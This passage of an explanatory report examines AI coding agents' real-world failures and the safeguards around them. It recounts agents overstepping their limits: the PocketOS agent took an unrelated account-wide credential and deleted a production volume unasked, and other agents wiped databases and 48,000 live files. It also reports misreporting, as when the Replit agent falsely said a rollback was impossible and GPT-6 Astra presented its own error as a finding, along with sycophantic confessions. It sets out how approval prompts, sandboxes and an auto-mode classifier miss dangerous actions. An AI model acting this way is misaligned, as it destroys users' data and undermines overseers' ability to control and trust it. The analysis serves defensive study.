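The newest model in METR's study dates from 2025, and METR acknowledges that later ones might do better. Epoch AI has tried much newer models on its own work, most of which has no automatic test. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the first round, held in October, in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and about as much background as a new employee would get, and made one attempt at each task without help.

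In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch's graders judged the models' work by the criteria they would apply to an employee's. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye warn that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to replacing anyone, because they may have met the easier criteria. Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if a person had submitted it.

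In one research task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then reported the missing answers as an important finding about those models' abilities. The program ran and produced data, so ordinary software tests would have passed. A colleague who asked why so many answers were blank would probably have found the mistake in minutes.

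*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) covers six newer models, and again none met the standard for employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models recycled existing ideas, had trouble identifying the most important findings, and tended to settle for their first attempt. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

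Those last two habits probably reinforce each other. An agent that overrates its own work will stop too soon if no failing test prompts another attempt. Asking the same model to review the draft may not help much.

The evaluation is small, and Epoch set the standard and did the grading. Epoch also dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably, which lowers the average for the remaining tasks. Only part of the work was programming, and in the October round the leading models did best on well-defined jobs such as coding and data analysis. But METR got a similar result in its November tests. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful.

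### Would a round of review have fixed the patches?

The agents in METR's study couldn't revise their patches after a critical review, as human contributors can. The human patches used for comparison were the versions that the projects finally merged, often after review and revision, so METR was in effect comparing agents' first drafts with people's finished work.

METR accepts this objection. It says that it isn't comparing people and AI under equal conditions, and it thinks better prompts and more feedback could solve many of the problems with code quality and project standards. It claims only that a high test score can make people overestimate how useful an agent will be without that extra help, not that agents lack the ability to pass review. For a fairer comparison, it suggests measuring how long agents and people each take to produce a finished patch.

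The objection therefore affects the explanation for the rejections more than the result itself. A rejection was a feedback failure if the agent could have repaired its patch after reading the maintainer's comments, and a model failure if it would have failed again. METR's data can't separate the two. Complaints about conventions are probably the easiest to fix, because a comment such as "use `sameEmail` here" specifies the exact change. A patch based on a misunderstanding of the problem may need several rounds of feedback.

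Review also takes a person's time. In the login example, the hard part is remembering that some old accounts have capitals in their addresses. Once the reviewer has pointed this out, the agent only has to change one line.

Many agent patches may get no such review. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* looked at 230 agent-written pull requests merged in May and early June 2026, and found no human reviewer on GitHub for 44.3% of them. For Codex, the median time from pull request to merge was 11 minutes. The sample is small, and a developer may have read the code without leaving a review on GitHub.

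Some large projects now use AI models for part of their code review. According to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026), an AI reviewer can approve changes submitted by maintainers of the machine-learning library PyTorch. The system is modelled on one at Meta that automatically merges low-risk changes after safety checks, a risk score and a review by a language model. OpenAI and Anthropic describe similar systems, in which people still review the risky changes.

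An AI reviewer can find real bugs, as Opus 4.7 did when it rechecked Claude Code's faulty changes. But the models in Epoch's evaluation overrated their own work, and a model that does this is a poor choice to approve its own patches. No reviewer, human or AI, can protect Ben's account without knowing that addresses like his exist.

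## PocketOS: a production database deleted in nine seconds

A command sent to a live service can do damage at once, whereas a bad patch usually does no harm until someone merges it, and Git keeps the old version. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database with one command in nine seconds. PocketOS is a small company whose software handles bookings, payments and vehicle tracking for car rental firms.

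PocketOS used Cursor, an AI code editor, running Claude Opus 4.6. Most of what we know comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post on X by the company's founder, Jer Crane. Crane published the post on 25 April and wrote that the deletion had happened "yesterday", on a Friday. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* also gives 24 April, but Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, implies that it happened on 25 April.

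### From a credential mismatch to a deleted volume

The agent was doing routine work in staging, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, it decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. A volume is a unit of storage that holds a database's files.

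To do this it needed a credential for Railway's API, and it found one in a file that had nothing to do with its task. PocketOS had created the credential to add and remove web domains. The agent then sent Railway a request from the command line. This is a simplified version:

```
curl -X POST <address of Railway's API>
     -H "Authorization: Bearer <the credential>"
     -d 'volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...")'
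```

The request identified the volume only by its ID, with no indication of whether it belonged to staging or production. The agent later wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging, but the volume held the production database. Railway's API accepted the credential and deleted the volume without requiring confirmation. Deleting the volume also deleted its backups.

The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored the old backup and helped its customers reconstruct the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the rest of the data.

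Crane eventually got in touch with Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on Sunday, and Leib reports that Cooper's team restored the data within 30 minutes. According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), the recovery was apparently complete. Crane says he had alerted Cooper on X within ten minutes of the deletion, so most of his wait came before those 30 minutes.

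### A credential for the whole account

Crane wrote that every Railway credential is effectively all-powerful. Mahmoud Abdelwahab contradicts this in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway offers credentials that cover a whole account, one workspace or one project, and the agent found one that covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway didn't make the choice obvious, and that the easiest route produced a credential with more access than the job needed.

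Both are partly right. The Daily WTF, a site about software disasters, tried creating a project credential and found no way to restrict it to particular operations. Even the narrowest kind of credential allows every operation within one environment, such as staging or production. A credential for staging alone would have prevented the deletion. But if PocketOS needed to manage domains in production, even the narrowest credential for that job would also have allowed someone to delete the production volume.

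Railway's *Public API* documentation likewise lists limits on where a credential works but none on what it can do there. In *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*, dimau asked for a read-only credential, and the accepted answer was that Railway has none. As a partial alternative, an app that connects through a browser login can request viewer, member or admin access, and the user chooses which workspaces or projects the app can reach.

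### Deletion without an undo

If Crane had deleted the same volume from Railway's website, he would have had 48 hours to undo the deletion. The API call the agent used deleted volumes immediately. A Railway employee explained in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* that the grace period had existed for some time but this API call bypassed it.

Railway has since given API deletions the same 48-hour delay, which it announced on 1 May in *Changelog #0288*. Crane had asked for a confirmation step that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. The Daily WTF is sceptical because most cloud companies' APIs have no such step and treat a valid credential as proof that the caller intends the request. Scripts that run overnight also have nobody to answer a text message. A delay lets those scripts keep working, but it only helps if someone notices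 the mistake in time, and Crane noticed within minutes.

The 48-hour grace period for deleting a volume apparently doesn't apply to wiping one. The reply to *Production Data Loss* (muckenhammer-create, 2026), a request in May for help with a lost database, distinguished between the two.

### Backups that disappeared with the data

Crane said that Railway stored the backups in the same volume as the data, so they offered no protection against losing the volume. Abdelwahab said the deletion only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site. The recovery shows that a copy survived, but Crane couldn't see or restore it himself, and for two days he had no assurance that it existed.

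The risk was publicly known. Railway's *Backups* page warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and a customer, tlonny, had asked about this danger in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)* months before the incident. By contrast, Google Cloud's *About backups* describes a storage service that keeps backups independently of the volume, so a customer can still restore them after deleting the volume.

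Railway now also delays the deletion of backups, and in May it added the ability to restore a database to any point in roughly the past four weeks. But Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* says that only a copy customers export and keep elsewhere will survive the deletion of a volume or project.

### A guess that nobody checked

According to the agent's later explanation, it didn't read Railway's documentation or check whether staging and production shared the volume. This resembles the most common error in the Terminal-Bench runs, in which an agent acted on an unverified assumption about the machine. Those errors usually resulted in a failed task, whereas this one led to an action that the agent couldn't undo.

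The repair test gives a different answer for each of the four conditions:

| Condition | Change that might have helped | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Account-wide credential on disk | Keep it out of the agent's reach, or limit it to domain changes | Permissions |
| Immediate deletion through the API | Make the deletion reversible for 48 hours | Closest to tools |
| Backups deleted with the volume | Keep a copy somewhere else | None of the four |
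| Unchecked guess about the volume | Tell the agent what the volume holds, or show it before deletion | Context or feedback |

Only the first and last changes could have stopped the agent from deleting the volume. A reversible deletion would still have interrupted the service, but Crane could have restored it himself. PocketOS needed a separate backup regardless of the agent's design, because a disk failure or an employee's mistake could also have destroyed the data.

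The guess was also a failure of the model. The agent's explanation opens with an emphatic instruction never to guess, apparently one of PocketOS's own rules, so a model that followed instructions more reliably would have asked first. For the same reason, another general warning probably would not have helped. A specific note that this volume held production data might have worked better, because it would have corrected the agent's false assumption. An approval prompt for each command, or a sandbox that blocked access to Railway, could have prevented the deletion even if the agent still assumed wrongly.

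### Cursor, Railway or PocketOS

Crane blamed Cursor and Railway. He stressed that PocketOS had paid for the best model and had written explicit safety rules, as vendors advise. Cursor advertised guardrails that can stop commands from destroying production systems, but they hadn't worked. He considered Railway's failures arguably worse because they were built into the platform and affected every customer. He concluded that instructions to a model are only advice, so the services an agent can reach have to enforce the limits.

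Cooper attributed the deletion to a "rogue customer AI" that had an unrestricted credential and used an old part of the API. Abdelwahab likewise says that the agent skipped protections Railway had already built, but he accepts that the API and the process for creating credentials needed to change. He also promotes a product called Guardrails, which Railway had released on 3 April, three weeks before the incident. It would not have helped, because at the time of his post its two policies restricted only public web addresses and public network connections.

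Many readers blamed PocketOS. The Daily WTF argues that the company left a powerful credential where an agent could find it, didn't read the documentation about backups, and relied on one supplier for both its data and its backups. It also criticizes Railway's credentials and handling of backups, and says that a disaster like this never has a single cause.

Some of The Daily WTF's criticism goes further than the evidence. It says PocketOS kept the credential in its source code, but Crane mentions only an unrelated file, and Abdelwahab says the credential was on the user's machine. It also suggests that the company had turned off Cursor's approval prompts, but Crane's post doesn't say what the settings were. It defends Cursor by pointing out that Cursor's documentation promises less protection for outside services connected as tools. However, the agent sent the request with an ordinary shell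 command, not through Railway's connected tools, and the passage Crane quotes from Cursor's documentation explicitly mentions shell commands.

Crane later accepted part of the blame. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* quotes him as saying, "Our mistake was having a production key on our computer." But he compared the missing safeguards to car airbags that turn out not to exist after a driver has paid for them. Tom's Hardware had found no public statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery.

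These accounts mostly agree about the events but disagree about who should have prevented them. PocketOS could have protected only itself by removing one credential from one computer, whereas Railway could change the API for all its customers, including those who had never thought about the problem. That is a good reason for Railway to act, even if PocketOS was careless.

### Why the agent's confession explains little

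Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the database. The agent replied that it had guessed instead of verifying, had run a destructive command without permission, and had violated every principle it was given. Crane presented this as the agent "on the record". News reports generally called it a confession, many of them in the headline.

A model writes such a reply like any other text, from what is in its context. By then the context included the safety rules, the command, the bad result and a question from an unhappy user. The Daily WTF points out that the agent could list the rules it had broken because they were in its context. Live Science adds that agents can be sycophantic, giving users the answer they seem to want. An apology that admits everything was therefore a likely reply to Crane's question, whatever caused the deletion.

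The agent's reply also overstates how clearly its rules banned the deletion. To prove that it broke them, the agent quoted an instruction against destructive Git commands, such as overwriting a project's shared history. Deleting a volume through Railway's API is far worse, as the agent argued, but it isn't a Git command, so the quoted rule didn't forbid it. Crane says there were other safety rules, and the instruction not to guess seems to have been one of them.

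The Daily WTF goes too far in the other direction when it says that a language model can't explain its reasoning at all. Parts of the confession are easy to check, because the session record would show whether the agent had looked up the volume or opened Railway's documentation before it sent the request. The claim that it had assumed the volume belonged only to staging is harder to check, because an assumption may leave no trace in the commands. The best test would be to restart the agent many times from just before the deletion, changing one thing at a time, as Woolford and Suzuki did for the plan that an agent abandoned after compaction.

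The state of a database can also be better evidence than an agent's answers to questions. Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* describes another database in which some groups of tables were empty and one was untouched. All the empty groups belonged to Prisma, a database tool. A general deletion command would have emptied everything, so the pattern pointed to a Prisma command. The article credits an AI with diagnosing its own mistake, but the evidence was the state of the tables, which a person could check.

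An agent can even suggest that it caused a loss that never happened. In *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* (May 2026), danniel-porto reported that Railway's own assistant had erased a volume and told the user to look for a backup. The user's screenshots showed that the assistant had only proposed the change. Railway holds such changes for review, and this one was marked "Discarded", so the data should still have been there.

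### Replit in July 2025

The best-known previous case happened nine months earlier on Replit, a service for building and running software with an AI agent. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, had been working with the agent for nine days when it deleted his app's production database, which held a list of business executives. He had declared a code freeze, meaning nothing was supposed to change.

The agent then gave Lemkin false information about recovery. In posts reproduced by LatestLY, he says the agent told him that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried the rollback anyway and it worked. The Stack quotes documentation that says a rollback includes database changes, so the correct answer was available. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options.

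According to Tom's Hardware, when Lemkin questioned the agent about its motives, it said that it had "panicked instead of thinking", and when asked to rate the severity of what it had done, it answered 95 out of 100. Sean Goedecke, in *Do not yell at the language model*, notes that Lemkin also asked for a grovelling apology letter, and argues that forcing a model to admit mistakes is a bad idea. If Lemkin had believed what the agent said about the rollback, he might have given up on data he could recover in full.

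Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. The company began automatically separating development databases from production ones, improved its rollback system and built a planning mode in which the agent can't change anything. Replit's *Data recovery* documentation now describes a separate way to restore each kind of database. Separating the databases limits the agent's permissions, so it would protect Lemkin's data even if the agent ignored the freeze again.

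### A comparison that emptied 22 tables

A newer model confused a production database with a test database in a less obvious way. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) dates the case to 28 July 2026. A developer had connected Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, to the live database of a personal website. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that the developer let the agent explore the code, run commands and fix problems with the database's structure.

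The project used Prisma, which lets programmers describe a database's tables in code. When the description changes, Prisma writes a migration, a file of commands that makes the same change in the real database. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a database's structure. The command is normally harmless, but to find out what structure the old migrations produce, Prisma first empties a disposable "shadow database" and then replays them all in it from the beginning.

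The agent gave Prisma the production database's address for the shadow database. Prisma therefore cleared all 22 tables and began rebuilding them from an outdated migrations folder. The site lost its users, reviews, likes and almost 130 entries about software tools. Two tables, for blog posts and API keys, disappeared because the old migrations had never contained them. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

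This time the agent reported the loss promptly and accurately, which was much more useful than the false report in the Replit case. It stopped to check for damage, then told the developer that the database was gone and took the blame. But an agent that accurately reports what happened may still misjudge whose fault it was. Antipov puts much of the blame on the developer's decision to give the agent unrestricted access to production.

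People may on average have a sense of the difference between staging and production that agents lack, as Abdelwahab and Railway's changelog both suggest, but a person can make this mistake without an agent. In *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, azarapersi reported running the same Prisma command with the same wrong address and losing every table in a live business's database. The post doesn't mention an agent. Railway replied automatically that it couldn't restore data a user had deleted, so not every customer can expect the recovery PocketOS got.

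### Prisma's case against its own tool

Two days after the July incident, Prisma published *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, in which Madden (2026) argues that such disasters "aren't really agent failures" but failures of tools. Database tools have traditionally relied on users to know what they are doing and accept the consequences, and agents run into the dangers faster than people do.

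Madden also criticizes Prisma's own past design. Older versions displayed a suggestion to run `prisma migrate reset`, which emptied the whole database, whenever the database reached a state that Prisma couldn't handle. Other commands stopped with a warning that included the option to override it, such as `--accept-data-loss`. For an agent trying to make a command succeed, the obvious next step is to run the reset or add the override. In one case Madden cites, an agent given a request about a single field deleted 87 tables because the project's settings pointed to the production database.

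Prisma first tried stronger warnings. Prisma's *ORM 6.15.0, AI Safety Guardrails for Destructive Commands & More* describes a check that recognises popular agents, including Claude Code and Cursor, and refuses to reset a database until a person explicitly agrees. On 17 July 2026, Prisma (2026) extended the check to a second destructive command. The agent in the July incident ran a comparison rather than either of these commands, and Prisma emptied shadow databases without asking for confirmation.

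Prisma 8 removes the dangerous actions instead:

| Older versions | Prisma 8 |
|---|---|
| A command empties the whole database | No such command exists |
| Planning a migration may require a shadow database, which Prisma empties | Prisma compares two descriptions of the structure without connecting to a database |
| One option accepts any data loss | The option accepts only the deletions listed in the current plan |
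| A migration runs on whatever database the settings point to | A migration refuses to run unless the database has the expected version of the structure |
| Some errors suggest a reset | Errors give steps that are also safe in production |

The second change would have prevented the July deletion, because there would have been no field for the wrong address. Under the repair test, the deletion is therefore a clear tools failure. It was also a permissions failure, since a read-only credential would have saved the tables too.

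The fourth change protects less than Madden implies when he says that a migration will stop if the settings point to the wrong database. Prisma checks the version of the database's structure, not which database it is, so a migration meant for staging will pass the check and run on production if both have the same version. An agent can also accept the listed deletions itself, or remove a table from the description. Madden points out that a reviewer can see such a change, but this helps only if someone reviews it.

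Prisma has a commercial interest in presenting the problem as one its new version can solve, and Madden gives no figures for how many losses the redesign has prevented. He does acknowledge its main weakness, which is that no tool can stop an agent that holds the production credential from connecting directly to the database and running any command. For databases that Prisma hosts, the company plans a service that carries out migrations remotely, so the agent would hold a credential for requesting migrations but not one for the database.

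Even that arrangement wouldn't have prevented the deletion at PocketOS, because the agent never connected to the database. It asked the hosting company to delete the storage that held the database, using a credential PocketOS had created for managing domain names.

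## Approval prompts, sandboxes and a deletion of 48,000 files

A coding agent can usually delete files on the computer where it runs, so it can destroy data without a hosting company's credential. In late September 2026, a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds.

The news reports all rely on that post, which is no longer on Reddit. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* treats the deletion as an allegation. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* states it as fact, but summarises TechRadar and adds no evidence. Antipov (2026) gives a fuller account in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* and notes that the size of the loss has not been independently confirmed. The explanation of the cause also comes from the developer,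 though it is consistent with how Windows works.

### How a clean-up reached the live files

The developer was using Claude Code to repair software that analyses historical data on stock options. According to Internetua's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on Fadilpašić's *'I broke something'* (2026), the agent was told to copy the files it needed, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. The first 10 of 11 repair tasks went well. The last was to rebuild the "mirror", the set of copies used for testing.

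An existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old one. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that lead to other folders elsewhere on the disk. To many programs a junction looks like an ordinary folder. Here is a simplified layout with invented names:

```
C:\mirror\
    fixes\      ordinary folder, holds copies
    prices\     junction, leads to C:\live\prices
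C:\live\
    prices\     ordinary folder, holds the originals
```

A simple clean-up script opens each folder inside the mirror and deletes the files it finds. In `fixes`, those files are copies. But `C:\mirror\prices` is a junction, so Windows redirects the script to `C:\live\prices`, where it deletes the originals, even though every path it uses begins with `C:\mirror`. A safe script checks whether a folder is a junction and, if so, removes the link without opening it. According to the developer's analysis, the agent's script left the junctions in place and emptied the folders they pointed to.

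The script logged 55,550 deleted files. Of these, 7,332 belonged to the old mirror, and the developer concluded that the other 48,218 were live. The script also deleted files in the `.git` folder, which holds the project's history. According to Internetua, Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had the contents needed to restore them. The developer had no up-to-date copy in a remote repository, and many replies on Reddit criticised him for that.

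The agent then told him to stop and read its message because it had broken something. The report was quick and accurate, but the script had already finished.

The agent had been told not to touch the originals, and nothing in the paths showed that it was touching them. Under the repair test, a note about the junctions, a trial run that listed each file's real location, or a rule that stopped commands from writing to the live folder would probably have helped. A more careful model would also have checked for junctions before deleting anything.

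Other agents have had similar accidents. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, also one person's account, a user of OpenAI's forum reported losing about 240 GB of files. The user had earlier redirected the Downloads, Documents and Videos folders to a second drive, and had asked Codex to move some source code there.

### Rules, prompts and the sandbox

One way Claude Code limits an agent is through permission rules, which allow an action, forbid it, or require the user's approval each time. For example, the rule `Bash(git push *)` can make Claude Code ask before the agent uploads any commits. Anthropic stresses that Claude Code, not the model, enforces these rules, so they hold even if the model doesn't follow the instructions in CLAUDE.md.

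The permission mode determines what happens to actions that no rule covers. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks before editing a file or running most commands. The `bypassPermissions` mode skips these prompts, although Anthropic says that rules that forbid an action still apply.

Rules and approval prompts depend on someone or something judging a command before it runs, which is hard when the command runs a script. A prompt to run a program called `rebuild_mirror` looks like exactly what the developer asked for, and he would have had to read the script and remember the junctions to find the danger.

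A sandbox's limits hold whatever a command tries to do, so they don't depend on anyone judging the command in advance, as a guide from the University of Vermont points out. By default, a sandboxed command in Claude Code can write only to the working folder, a temporary folder and any others the user has added, and it needs approval to reach a new network address. Because these limits apply while the command runs, Claude Code can start sandboxed commands without asking. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing cut the number of prompts by 84% in the company's own use.

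Anthropic says Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and covers only shell commands and the programs they start. Claude's file-editing tools and any connected services run outside it. If the sandbox can't start, for example because a package is missing, Claude Code runs the commands without it unless the user has chosen a stricter setting. When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may ask to rerun it outside, but a separate setting turns that option off.

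Claude Code has no sandbox on ordinary Windows, so the developer would have had to run it in WSL2, a Linux environment inside Windows. If he had then started the session in the mirror folder, and the live project lay outside it, the sandbox should have blocked the deletions. But if he had started in the live project, the script could still have deleted everything there, because the sandbox allows writing in the working folder.

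### Why people stop reading the prompts

Users approve nearly every request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the share at 93%, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97%. Most commands are harmless and approving them is correct, so these rates don't prove that users are careless. But seeing mostly harmless commands also makes users pay less attention over time.

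Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer sees 100 prompts a day and should refuse one in 1,000. A dangerous command then appears about once every two working weeks. Spending ten seconds on each prompt would take almost 17 minutes a day, nearly all of it on harmless commands, and each prompt also interrupts other work. A quick "yes" almost always has a good result, and the developer gets much more practice at approving commands than at spotting dangerous ones.

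Anthropic tested how well people review approval prompts in a coding study with 1,053 paid professional testers. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in the session, but only about 5% did when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

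Paid testers in an artificial project have less to lose than developers working on their own code, so those developers may refuse more often. The lower stakes are a weaker explanation for the decline within a session, because they were the same from the start.

Many developers also switch the prompts off. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Many of these rules allow anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which Anthropic considers essentially the same as allowing any command. A quarter of interactive sessions start in `bypassPermissions` mode. A strict default therefore protects fewer people than it seems to, because some respond by turning it off.

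### Auto mode

Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, in which a second model decides whether an action can go ahead. The company released a preview on 24 March 2026, and on 14 August it began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans.

The second model doesn't check most actions. Claude Code lets the agent read and search files without this check, and also edit files inside the project, because version control can usually reverse those edits. It also follows the user's permission rules, but suspends any that are broad enough to allow arbitrary code. Everything else, including most shell commands, goes to the second model, a classifier instructed to block actions that are destructive, hard to reverse or outside what the user authorised. Anthropic's examples of such actions include looking for other credentials after a login error, as the agent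 at PocketOS did.

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same information more carefully and makes the final decision. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic published these error rates:

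| Error | Actions tested | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked a harmless action | 10,000 from employees' real work | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Allowed an action that went beyond the user's request | 52 from real sessions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Allowed an attempt to send private data outside | 1,000 artificial examples | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage reduces wrongful blocks from about 850 to 40 in 10,000 actions, but it also lets through more of the dangerous actions. The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure for accidents, but it is based on about nine misses out of 52, so its standard error is about five percentage points.

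In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (pull request) doesn't clearly authorise overwriting the branch's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its side effects.

Auto mode did much better than the paid testers, blocking 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so adding a tired human reviewer to the classifier would have made very little difference in this experiment.

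Evidence from real use is weaker. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have done different work in each. Sessions in the two modes may also have been flagged for different reasons.

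It isn't clear that auto mode would have prevented the deletion of the 48,000 files. The classifier examines scripts that the agent writes, so it could have detected that this one didn't check for junctions. However, it receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision, and the tool results, because they might contain hostile instructions. If a folder listing had shown the junctions, the classifier would not have received it, only the request to rebuild a mirror and the script that deleted the old one.

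Anthropic has since filled a similar gap for Git by giving the classifier the repository's current status before a command that could discard unsaved work. It could also give the classifier the real locations of files before a mass deletion, but it hasn't announced such a check.

### Small risks over many commands

Even a very reliable agent can cause an accident if it runs enough commands. Suppose that each command has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing serious damage, and that the chances are independent. The chance of at least one such event in 10,000 commands is

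1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%.

The 1 in 10,000 figure is an illustration, not a measured rate. If 50 developers each had an agent that ran 40 commands a day, the team would reach 10,000 commands in one working week.

A check that stops a share of the dangerous commands lowers the risk for each command. Applying Anthropic's results to the same invented risk gives:

| Check | Dangerous commands stopped | Chance of at least one serious event in 10,000 commands |
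|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 63% |
| Human approval, at the testers' rate | 13.6% | 58% |
| Auto mode, at its rate on 52 real actions | 83% | 16% |
| Auto mode, at its rate on the testers' commands | 89% | 10% |

At the best of these rates, the chance reaches 63% again after about 91,000 commands. The 50 developers would reach that chance in nine weeks instead of one, or sooner if auto mode also encourages them to run agents for longer.

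In practice, the risks of different commands are not independent. In the terminal runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, agents were far more likely to take a wrong step after another wrong step. For the same average damage, this clustering makes a week without harm more likely, but a bad session can include several harmful commands. Risk also varies greatly between commands. Deleting a folder, for example, is much riskier than listing its contents.

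The calculation also leaves out the size of each accident. The clean-up script could count as a single command, yet it deleted more than 48,000 live files. In a May 2026 post, Anthropic distinguishes between supervising what an agent does and restricting what it can do. Supervision makes accidents rarer, but any probabilistic check will miss some. A sandbox, or the delayed deletion that Railway added after the PocketOS incident, limits how much one missed command can destroy.

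### Kiro's agent, which mostly reads

Some jobs require an agent to have very little write access. Amazon's Kiro team uses an agent to investigate alarms from the service that connects Kiro's users to AI models. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) reports that 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read information. The remaining 3.1% are few enough to put behind an approval step or another control. The agent has read-only access to Amazon's cloud accounts, so it can't delete a production system because of a mistaken guess.

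In one case, an alarm went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning because models' responses were stalling partway through. The agent took measurements, ruled out competing explanations and recommended a next step. It posted its diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds after the alarm. The engineer on call read the evidence and gave a decision in a one-sentence reply.

This arrangement uses a person's attention far better than a stream of prompts does, because the engineer has one important decision to make, with the evidence already collected. In 10,000 calls, this agent would make 310 that can change something. If the invented 1 in 10,000 risk applied only to those calls, the chance of a serious event would be about 3%.

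Read-only access isn't completely safe, because a misleading diagnosis can still lead an engineer to do the wrong thing. Amazon also has a commercial interest in Kiro, and one fast investigation doesn't show how often the agent is right. A coding agent couldn't work under the same limits because its job is to change files, but it could have read-only access to production and the original data while it edits a separate copy. In the September accident, the copy wasn't really separate because of the junctions.

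### What stricter limits cost

The main drawback of approval prompts is that someone has to be there to answer them. Anthropic says in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) that its cautious defaults prevent people from starting a large task and walking away. One engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* started an agent at 10 p.m. The agent worked until 5 a.m., and the engineer had three pull requests by morning. With manual approval, the agent would have waited at its first prompt until the engineer woke up.

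Anthropic also reports that auto mode users at organisations on its Team and Enterprise plans produce about 25% more pull requests. People who choose auto mode may already be heavier users of agents, so the mode may not have caused the whole difference. More pull requests don't necessarily mean more useful work, since somebody still has to review them.

A sandbox takes less time at each step than approval prompts do, but more time to set up. Developers have to add a setting when the agent needs a new network address or a folder outside the project, and some programs don't run in a sandbox. Developers who find this too much trouble may turn the sandbox off, as many have done with prompts. Pushing commits to a remote repository takes seconds and doesn't restrict the agent. It wouldn't have prevented the September deletion, but it would have preserved any files the developer had pushed.

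Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves. Reviewing fewer, larger decisions may help them stay attentive. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are asked to approve, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They probably reject many of those plans because of the design of the work, not its safety. A plan for the September task could have been as simple as "delete the old mirror and rebuild it", and a developer who had forgotten about the junctions would have had no reason to reject it.

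## 20,574 real sessions: what developers object to

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 sessions from 1,639 public code projects and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. Lasting damage, such as the lost databases and folders that make the news, was very rare. Far more often, agents went against instructions, misunderstood requests or reported that work was finished when it wasn't.

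### Finding the complaints

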